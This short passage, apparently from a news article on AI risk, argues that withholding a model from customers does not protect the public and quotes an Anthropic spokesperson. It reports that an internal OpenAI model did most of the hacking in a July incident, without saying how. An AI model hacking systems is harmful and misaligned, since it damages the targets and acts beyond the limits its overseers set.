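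Withholding a model from customers also doesn't protect the public from it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model that did most of the hacking in July had no customers, and OpenAI had never intended to offer it to any.
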